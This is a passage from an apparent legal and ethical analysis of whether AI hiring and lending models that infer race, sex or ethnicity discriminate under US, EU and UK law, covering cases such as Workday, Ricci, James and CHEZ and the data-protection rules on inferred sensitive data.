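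The Court refused to read the same rule into the Constitution in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police had failed a test of verbal skills about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments, prohibits only purposeful discrimination. Unequal results can be evidence of discriminatory purpose, but they usually don't prove it on their own.

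*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) then made discriminatory purpose hard to prove. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute priority for many public jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators obviously knew this would put women at a disadvantage. The Court said that knowing this didn't amount to a discriminatory purpose. Challengers had to show that the state chose the policy "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

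In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had given its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that discarding the results because of the race of the people who passed was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

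### Who has to prove what

Someone who claims disparate treatment in hiring can use direct evidence, such as an email that mentions the applicant's race. Most people have no such email. They can instead follow the steps that the Supreme Court laid down in 1973:

1. The applicant shows that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
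3. The applicant shows that this wasn't the real reason.

A disparate-impact case doesn't require anyone's motive. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law-review article on AI hiring, sets out the steps:

1. The applicant identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
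3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs without the significant effect, and that the employer refused to adopt.

As a rule of thumb for the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest rate for any group.

We can apply both claims to the hiring model whose last representation holds a qualification score and the applicant's group. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with scores spread evenly from 3 to 12 in group A and from 1 to 10 in group B. The employer interviews everyone whose result is 6 or more.

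| What the model does with the group | Interviews, A | Interviews, B | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 700 | 500 | No | Yes, unless the score is related to the job |
| Subtracts two points in B | 700 | 300 | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, and hard to justify |
| Adds two points in B | 700 | 700 | Yes, if someone intended it | No |

A probe would identify everyone's group from any of the three models. Only the model that ignores the group has no disparate-treatment problem, and only the one that adds points has no disparate-impact problem. So neither the probe nor the interview rates can show whether a model is lawful.

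### Is an inferred attribute a reason?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual legal test of causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The definition of use works the same way. If resetting an applicant's encoded group turns a rejection into an interview, the group was a cause of the rejection in roughly the legal sense.

It probably doesn't matter that the model inferred the group from other data, since a manager who rejects people for looking Black has also inferred their race. Lohaus and colleagues, who found that image classifiers trained for parity sort people by apparent sex, make this argument about photographs. They say that if a model can't commit disparate treatment because it was given only a picture, then no one can discriminate on the basis of appearance.

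Their main precedent, *Hunt v. Cromartie*, is weaker than they suggest. They say the challengers in this dispute over a North Carolina voting district proved that location had served as a proxy for race. But the Supreme Court's 1999 decision only sent the case back for a trial, and in 2001 the Court ruled that the challengers hadn't proved their claim. Most Black voters in the state voted Democratic, so a map drawn to gather Democrats would look much like a map drawn to gather Black voters. It is hard to prove that a model used race for the same reason when race is correlated with a legitimate feature.

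A model's accuracy is a weak defence. Los Angeles once required female employees to pay about 15% more into their pension fund than men, because women live longer on average. The statistics were correct, but in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't outlive the average man. A hiring model that marks down women because past data show them leaving jobs sooner would have the same problem, even if the pattern were real.

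### Whose intent counts?

A model has no intentions that a court could examine, so a disparate-treatment claim must rest on the intentions of a person or company. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, which screens applicants for employers, and that every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour.

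Workday argued that the discrimination statutes didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejects this argument. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and that employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes giving that job to software from giving it to a person.

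At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but hides this from employers. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin pointed out that if the vendor were also exempt, nobody would be liable for a deliberately racist tool. Treating the vendor as the employers' agent allows a court to hold it liable.

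It doesn't close the gap for a tool that nobody designed to discriminate. Suppose a network learns from old hiring decisions to subtract points from Black applicants, and neither the vendor nor the employer ever finds out. The model uses race, but nobody chose to make it do so. Disparate impact is then the more promising claim. In the same 2024 order, the judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

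Courts don't seem to have settled what happens when a vendor tests its model, discovers the penalty and sells the model anyway. Under *Feeney*, knowing about a harmful effect isn't the same as intending it. However, in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a policy that openly classifies people by sex is disparate treatment even if the motive is benign. The outcome might depend on whether a court saw the penalty as a racial classification that the vendor knowingly adopted or as a side effect that it failed to fix. I think the first description is better when resetting the encoded race changes decisions, because the classification is then part of how the model decides.

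### When no decision changes

If a model encodes race but never uses it, there is probably no discrimination claim. Title VII prohibits refusing to hire people or depriving them of opportunities because of race, and a model that never uses race does neither. Disparate-impact claims also require an effect on somebody.

In an intermediate case, the penalty lowers an applicant's score but doesn't change the decision. Suppose an applicant from B has a qualification score of 3, and the model that subtracts two points gives them a 1. They would have missed the cutoff of 6 even without the penalty. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited decisions in which race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if there were other factors. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the applicant can't get damages or the job, only remedies such as a declaration and lawyers' fees.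 Age claims are harder to win, because the applicant must prove that age changed the outcome.

Federal courts are also reluctant to hear complaints about information that is stored but never used. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages over the error, because the bureau had sent only those people's reports to outside businesses. The case suggests that a person couldn't recover much for a racial inference that never left the model, though it wasn't about discrimination.

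Credit law comes a little closer to regulating the information itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts some of the questions lenders may ask. In a final rule from April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law, treats an improper question about marital status or age as direct evidence that the lender may have considered the answer (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). This reasoning doesn't extend very well to a model that infers marital status, because a lender that asks a question has usually decided to collect the answer, whereas even networks with random weights encode some racial information from X-rays.

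### Proxies

Most of the legal literature on algorithms concerns discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) doubted that disparate treatment or disparate impact claims would work well against it. Disparate treatment seldom fits because discrimination by algorithms is usually unintentional. Disparate impact fits better, but an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job, and developers train models to predict legitimate, job-related outcomes. They also warned about "masking", in which a prejudiced employer deliberately chooses biased data or features and uses the algorithm to conceal the intent.

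Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define the problem more narrowly. They say a firm engages in proxy discrimination when a neutral feature is useful to it at least partly because the feature correlates with a protected attribute. A warehouse that tests whether applicants can lift heavy boxes will reject more women than men, but the test is useful because the job involves lifting heavy boxes, so it isn't proxy discrimination.

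A postcode, by contrast, can be useful only because it reveals group membership. Suppose 90% of borrowers in group A repay their loans and 70% in group B do, wherever they live. Group A makes up 80% of one postcode and 20% of another, and group B makes up the rest. The repayment rates in the two postcodes are then 86% and 74%, so a lender can profitably use postcode to predict repayment, even though it predicts nothing among borrowers from the same group.

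This can happen without anyone intending it. Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a protected attribute predicts the outcome and the firm withholds it from the model, the model will tend to learn to use substitutes. If the firm then deletes the obvious substitute, the model will learn to use a less obvious one. The theorems on parity without access to the attribute describe a similar pressure, but it comes from requiring equal outcomes rather than from requiring accuracy alone.

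In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), a paper on lending, Talia Gillis draws a broader conclusion. Traditional fair-lending law focuses heavily on the inputs to a decision. Gillis argues that this approach made sense when a loan officer looked at a few facts, but that it fails for models with many correlated inputs, because no list of forbidden proxies will ever be complete. She proposes that regulators test a lender's model on a set of borrowers and look at the outcomes.

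Her argument also counts against some uses of internal inspection. Demanding that a model's representations contain no race is much like demanding that its inputs contain none, and the same correlations cause problems for both. Testing whether a model uses race is less open to her objection, because it measures how the information affects decisions rather than whether it is available. But even that test wouldn't catch a lender whose model applies the same bad rule to everyone.

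The Workday case now includes a proxy claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the allegation that Workday's software rejects people based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Looking only at job qualifications doesn't answer the allegation, since an employment history is a job qualification and may also reveal an illness. Lin's ruling doesn't decide whether the allegation is true.

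### Are fairness corrections illegal?

In the cases so far, inferring a person's group has mostly hurt the person suing. A model that infers race or sex to equalise outcomes raises the same legal problem, because it also treats people differently on that basis.

In the 1980s, state employment agencies commonly reported job-test results as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so the same raw score could give a Black applicant a higher percentile than a white one. Congress stopped this in 1991 by prohibiting employers from adjusting scores, or using different cutoff scores, on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

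Lohaus and colleagues argue that some fair networks do what Congress banned. Their argument has three steps:

1. By design, their two-headed model in effect applies a separate cutoff to each inferred group.
2. Courts accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment. A federal appeals court said in 1994 that a plaintiff can show that similar employees outside the protected group systematically got better treatment, and that the evidence needn't be rigorously statistical.
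3. Networks trained with a fairness penalty can make nearly the same decisions as the two-headed model. If its pattern of decisions is evidence of disparate treatment, so is theirs.

They conclude that such networks are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the US. People whose ordinary score falls between the two cutoffs would have the best claims.

The third step treats people as "similar" when an ordinary model, trained without any fairness penalty, gives them similar scores. Lohaus and colleagues admit that this definition can be challenged. You can subtract an arbitrary group term from any classifier and call what's left the neutral score, so the score's existence proves nothing unless it measures something relevant. A defendant could therefore argue that the ordinary model learned from biased labels. Lohaus and colleagues cite a view that New Haven might have done better in *Ricci*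 if it had challenged how well its exam predicted performance.

The 1991 ban covers employment tests but not loans or medical scans, and it doesn't mention age or disability. Experiments on celebrity photographs can't show what any employer's software does.

Other scholars disagree about how much it matters that the developer used race only in training. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues thought it safest to build nondiscrimination into a model from the start rather than alter people's scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this seems safe only as long as nobody knows how the trained network works. Jason Bent goes further in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), arguing that combining racial data with a fairness constraint expresses an intent to treat races differently, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race. In *Measuring Algorithmic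 Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman takes almost the opposite view that using race isn't always disparate treatment, even in the final decision.

The law professor Pauline Kim gives the fullest defence of fairness corrections in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that being aware of race while designing a model isn't the same as treating people differently because of it. *Ricci* supports her, because New Haven's mistake was to cancel results after people had studied for the exam and passed it. The Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. No applicant has a right to the first model that a developer trains. A developer always has to choose what to predict, which data to use and which errors to tolerate, and may notice that some choices harm Black applicants more than others.

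I find this persuasive for many common corrections, such as collecting better data on a neglected group or replacing a biased target. It is less persuasive for a network that applies separate cutoffs to inferred groups. Race then affects individual decisions as well as the model's design, because the finished model can give two applicants with the same qualifications different decisions based on their inferred race. It would be odd if that were lawful only because an optimiser produced the rule. Approval rates don't show which kind of correction was made, so a court would need evidence about how the model decides.

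### The retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). The order told every federal agency to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and told the attorney general to start repealing the regulations that allow them under Title VI, the law on programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations that December.

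The order mainly argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into racial balancing, because equal results are the surest way to avoid a lawsuit. The worry has some basis, since New Haven acted on that fear and a network trained to equalise approval rates can end up sorting people by sex. But the law doesn't require equal results. An employer can defend an unequal result by showing that its practice is related to the job, a defence the order barely mentions.

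Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases and more claims from state agencies and private groups. In the Workday case, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had supported Mobley, citing its own guidance on AI and hiring. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but the case continued. Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims about age, as two federal appeals courts have held. The judge disagreed in March, HR Dive reports.

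Credit law has changed more. The CFPB's final rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, states that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The previous regulation had recognised these claims since 1977. It let regulators challenge a neutral practice with unequal effects unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

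The legal argument is about the wording of ECOA. Title VII prohibits actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court has read such phrases as referring to effects. ECOA prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" race and other attributes, which the CFPB reads as banning only disparate treatment. Critics replied that the Court has also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that has no effects phrase, and that congressional reports from 1976 cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB answered that a nearby exemption in the housing law makes sense only if Congress expected disparate-impact claims, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA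 allows disparate-impact claims, and since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a judge could still side with the critics.

Under the rule's exception for proxies, lenders may not use neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if someone designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of those characteristics. This covers masking, but not the proxies that most worried Prince and Schwarcz, which models find without anyone intending it. Because the exception also covers advantaging people, a lender that picked features because they correlate with race, in order to approve more Black applicants, could be as exposed to liability as one that picked them to approve fewer.

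Several commenters warned that discriminatory intent would be especially hard to prove when AI models are involved. The CFPB replied that people could still bring claims about proxies and pretexts, and that Congress had chosen to leave any remaining gap. It also said that disparate-impact liability might burden developers of AI models that could expand credit.

The rule doesn't affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, so a Black applicant turned down for a mortgage can still bring a federal disparate-impact claim. Someone turned down for a credit card by a similar model would have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong about ECOA, or rely on state law.

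State AI laws differ on whether discrimination requires intent. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show that intent. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differential treatment or impact. In 2025, legislators postponed the act's start to June 2026.

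### Proving a model's reasons

A retreat from disparate impact makes internal evidence more important. An applicant challenging unjustified results can begin by counting approvals, without knowing how the model works, but one who must prove intentional discrimination has to show the reason for the decision. The CFPB now concentrates on finding direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), but a lending model leaves no emails that could show intent. Its own explanations may not help either. In the résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks, the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even when changing the applicant's name had changed the decision.

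A matched-pair test can sometimes supply the evidence without access to the model's weights. Where it can't, an applicant's expert might have to edit the encoded attribute inside the model and count how many decisions change, which would require the weights. A court can order a company to hand them over in a lawsuit, but a rejected applicant won't have them before suing.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind shows only that race changed the decision. The claim also requires proof that someone meant it to. For evidence of intent, a lawyer would look at the choices people made, such as the training objective, the features they selected and the test results they ignored. If courts accept Bent's argument, intent could, strangely, be easier to prove against a developer who adds a fairness penalty than against one whose model learned to penalise Black applicants from old records. This is because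 only the first developer has written an aim that refers to race into the code.

An intent standard can also discourage companies from checking whether their models use race, because a check may create evidence against them, and without one they can say they didn't know. Congress saw this problem in 1996 and made some voluntary tests under ECOA confidential, provided that the lender corrects what it finds. But the protection covers only tests that produce information a lender couldn't get from its loan and application files. Sending invented applicants to a branch qualifies, but rerunning past applications while switching the model's internal encoding of race may not. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the agency declined to add anything on the subject.

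## Do European and British laws restrict the inference itself?

European and British claimants don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Proving intent is often the main obstacle to a US claim of disparate treatment. European and British data protection laws can also apply to information about a person's ethnicity before anyone uses it to make a decision.

EU law and Britain's Equality Act 2010 both distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally cannot be defended this way, except when the attribute is age.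 *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment.

### A swimming pool, electricity meters and a promotion test

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age use its swimming pool for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went swimming, only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and did not intend to disadvantage men. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found direct discrimination, because Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

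The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ mounted its meters on poles at a height of six or seven metres in districts where most residents were Roma, and at less than two metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who isn't Roma, ran a shop in one of these districts and complained of discrimination. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that she could bring a claim, because the EU's race directive protects anyone who suffers less favourable treatment on grounds of ethnic origin, including someone else's.

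The CJEU held that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left the Bulgarian court to decide what the reasons were, but listed evidence that might count. For example, CHEZ had said that Roma were responsible for most meter tampering, but had offered no proof because it claimed this was common knowledge. If the evidence was enough to presume discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. Before the Bulgarian court gave judgment, CHEZ agreed to lower the meters, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

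*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned indirect discrimination. British civil servants had to pass a skills test to get promoted, and for unknown reasons the pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but they didn't have to explain its cause. The Home Office could still try to justify the test.

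Under *Essop*, an applicant who can show that a hiring model rejects people from their ethnic group at a higher rate doesn't have to explain how the model works. The ruling doesn't help the applicant much if the model selects that group and others at the same rate.

### When a proxy counts as the attribute

Most legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, which companies can try to justify. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this is a mistake, and that some algorithms in common use may discriminate directly. The three went on to develop the argument with Hilde Weerts (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*). It goes roughly like this:

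1. Some criteria are inseparable from a protected attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), the CJEU treated refusing to hire a woman because of her pregnancy as direct sex discrimination.
2. A model can learn to rely on such a criterion without anyone choosing it. For example, it might mark down graduates of a women's college.
3. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so it makes no difference that nobody chose the criterion.
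4. The employer therefore can't defend the model by showing that it is accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU rejected insurance premiums based on sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use, a distinction close to the one between encoding and use. A feature has proxy capacity if someone could recover the protected attribute from it. Proxy use means that the feature affects the model's predictions. A claimant must show both, and the legal tests are strict. The feature must have an "inextricable link" to the attribute, and it must have significantly influenced a decision that left the claimant worse off. A successful probe for ethnicity would therefore not be enough to show direct discrimination.

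Courts haven't settled how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected attribute. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute. The swimming pool's rule met this test because it disadvantaged only men, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64. The CJEU is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that banning only large, conspicuous religious, philosophical or political signs at work could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it refused to treat a person's country of birth as inseparable from their ethnic origin.

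Statistics alone also won't settle whether a category is legally inseparable from a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues found an association of only 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between sex and household role in US census data. Yet virtually everyone listed as a husband was male, so that category would almost certainly count as inseparable from sex. All 23 people in the data who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would probably not accept a link based on so few people.

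An inferred ethnicity may fail the British test because the model makes mistakes. Suppose it infers ethnicity correctly for 95% of applicants in each group and deducts points from everyone it places in group B. Out of 1,000 applicants from group A, 50 will also lose points, so not everyone at a disadvantage belongs to B. It would be odd if these mistakes protected the employer. A manager who rejects someone they wrongly believe to be Roma has still discriminated on grounds of ethnicity, and Nikolova could sue without being Roma. But this argument depends on the reason for the treatment, and the courts have worked out how to identify reasons only when a person makes the decision. Weerts and colleagues find no clear test for subconscious discrimination that could be applied to a model.

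Campbell and Smith's *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2022) proposes that direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards their protected attribute as a reason to do so. This definition would exclude most of these cases, because a model doesn't regard anything as a reason, and an employer who doesn't know what the model has learned doesn't regard the attribute as one. *James* seems hard to reconcile with this definition, though, since the council didn't see being male as a reason to charge anyone.

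Another worry is that direct discrimination could expand until it leaves little for indirect discrimination to cover. Weerts and colleagues accept that several features can together form an inseparable proxy. For example, if a boys' school began admitting girls in a particular year, attendance and age together could identify people who must be male. A neural network can combine hundreds of features this way, and nobody knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept as an inseparable proxy. Requiring that the model use the proxy limits the problem, because a model can contain many such combinations without relying on them.

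### Data that reveal ethnicity indirectly

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing it. It prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so stricter rules may apply to a model that encodes ethnicity than to one that encodes sex. British data protection law uses the same list.

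Case C-184/20 concerned data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests and published the declarations online with the names of their spouses or partners. Readers could often work out someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The CJEU (2022) held that data count as special category data if they can reveal a sensitive fact through "comparison or deduction". It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving sensitive information extra protection.

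The court went further in a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. Its adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had argued that customers' orders weren't health data if they allowed only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the customer's health (Fratini, 2024). A customer might be buying for somebody else, for example. The court disagreed and held that a probable link to the customer's health was enough to make the orders health data.

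The EU bans a few inferences outright. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, religion, sexual orientation or certain other characteristics. The ban wouldn't apply to a model that reads only résumés, and it probably wouldn't apply to a video-interview model that encodes race as a by-product, because that system's purpose isn't to infer race.

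### Is an unread representation personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that this includes a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments, because information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. When a hiring model computes a representation from an applicant's résumé and uses it to score that applicant, the representation also seems to qualify, at least while the system can connect it to the applicant. Nobody has to read the representation for it to qualify, just as a file about a named employee is personal data even if nobody opens it.

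It is harder to say whether the representation is also special category data. Arguably it is, because a probe can recover the applicant's ethnicity from it, which looks a lot like deduction. It may not matter that the employer has no interest in the applicant's ethnicity. In a 2023 case against Meta, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

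On the other hand, an employer without a probe has only a list of numbers that no one can interpret, whereas any reader could learn something from the partner's name in the Lithuanian case.

The wide reading may also cover too much. Many names and photographs suggest a person's ethnicity, so ordinary staff directories could count as special category data. Under the GDPR's preamble, photographs should not automatically be treated that way. If even a network with random weights encodes race, almost any system that processes images of people would need a special exception.

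A representation that nobody reads also harms privacy less than a public web page. In C-184/20, the CJEU considered how many people could see the data when it judged how serious the intrusion was. But the size of the audience affects whether a government can justify an intrusion, not which data are sensitive.

The rulings so far favour the wide reading, but none of them involved information that could be read only with a purpose-built tool. Britain's data protection regulator has taken a position closer to asking whether the model uses the information. In its guidance on AI, it advises organisations that they need a legal ground for special category data if a model infers such data to make predictions, even unintentionally.

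In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar distinction in a separate bill to amend the GDPR. As proposed, the bill would let developers leave sensitive data in a model if removing the data would take disproportionate effort, as long as they prevent it from being used to produce outputs. The bill was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

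### Permission to look for bias

To find out whether a model encodes ethnicity, an auditor normally needs to know some people's ethnicity. Even comparing selection rates requires this information. The auditor can ask people or guess from information such as their names, but under C-184/20 a reasonably good guess is likely to be special category data too. Restrictions on recording ethnicity, which are meant to protect people, can therefore make discrimination against them harder to detect.

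Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, including recruitment systems, to process special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception didn't cover the companies that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, or developers of other AI systems.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the use of special category data for this purpose, Mondaq reports. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and replaces it with a new Article 4a, which includes the extension but keeps the words "strictly necessary". Anyone relying on it must meet all of these conditions:

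- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
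- Its records explain why it needed these data.

Organisations could use Article 4a from 27 July 2026, when the amendment took effect, because the article is in a chapter of the AI Act that already applied. The preamble instead ties it to the Act's own date of application, generally 2 August 2026, but that date has also passed.

The same regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk recruitment systems, including the duty to look for bias, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private company's system already on the market by then will come under those requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Article 4a does not require those who gained permission through the extension to test for bias.

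The condition about synthetic data will probably lead auditors to use invented applicants. A matched-pair test doesn't need anyone's real ethnicity, and neither does an experiment that changes the encoded ethnicity of invented applicants, as Karvonen and Marks's results suggest. But tests on invented applicants can't show whether real ones get interviews at equal rates. The ban on access by other parties could also make it difficult to hire an outside auditor, and the deletion rule could make it difficult to repeat the audit when the applicant population changes.

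Article 4a doesn't apply in Britain, where the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, as long as they don't use the data to make decisions about particular people. Individuals can tell an organisation to stop using their data for this monitoring.

### A hiring model with equal interview rates

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and its model selects 600 people from each group for interviews. A probe can recover applicants' ethnicity from the model's representations with an AUC of 0.95.

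In the simplest version, both groups are equally qualified and the model never uses the encoded ethnicity. There is no direct discrimination, because nobody received worse treatment on grounds of ethnicity. Indirect discrimination would also be hard to prove, because neither group is at a disadvantage in getting interviews.

The earlier hiring model adds two points for group B. Qualification scores are again spread evenly from 3 to 12 in A and from 1 to 10 in B, and we assume for simplicity that the model always recognises an applicant's group correctly.

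| How the model ranks applicants | Interviews, A | Interviews, B |
|---|---|---|
| By qualification score alone | 700 | 500 |
| With two extra points for B | 600 | 600 |

Because of the extra points, 100 applicants from A who scored 6 missed out on interviews, while applicants from B who scored 5 got them. Those 100 people have a good claim of direct discrimination, and under *James* it is no defence that the employer meant well or didn't know. Both EU and British law allow some positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate on this basis in recruitment only if the candidate is as qualified as their rival. The model selects people with lower scores, so the employer would have to show that the scores understate those people's qualifications.

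The rejected applicants would have trouble discovering any of this, because the interview rates look fair. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU made an employer with an opaque pay system prove that it wasn't discriminating, but only where women's average pay was lower than men's. Cloisters' *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2* suggests that claimants could use a similar argument against opaque algorithms. These applicants couldn't show a disparity like the one in *Danfoss*, because the interview rates are equal. They could ask the employer for information, and under *CHEZ* a national court must make sure that a refusal to disclose doesn't defeat the directive's purpose. The amended AI Act also lets public equality bodies request documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems, which might reveal that the model adds points.

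Data protection law could apply to either version. If the representations are special category data, the employer needs an exception just to run the model. Explicit consent might not work, because people who need a job may not feel free to refuse. Article 4a wouldn't help with the first version, since it covers finding and correcting bias, not the everyday ranking of applicants. The employer could therefore break data protection law even if the model never uses ethnicity and treats every applicant equally.

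The version that adds points is harder to defend because it also fails the British regulator's test, since it infers ethnicity to make predictions. If no person has a meaningful role in the decision, the GDPR's separate limits on automated decisions based on special category data may apply. The employer might argue that Article 4a permits the extra points because they correct a bias. Even if a court agreed, the applicants from A could still sue for discrimination, because the article permits only the processing of the data.

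## Is it wrong to infer someone's group and then treat them equally?

An employer may break European data protection law by holding information about ethnicity, even if the information never affects a decision. That doesn't settle whether the employer has wronged anyone, and the moral question is easier to think about if we imagine a person in place of the model.

Ruth interviews Samuel for a job. She notices that he is Black, and she thinks less of Black people. But she fills in the firm's scoring sheet exactly as a fair interviewer would, and Samuel gets the same result he would have got if he were White. He never learns what she thought. Has Ruth wronged him?

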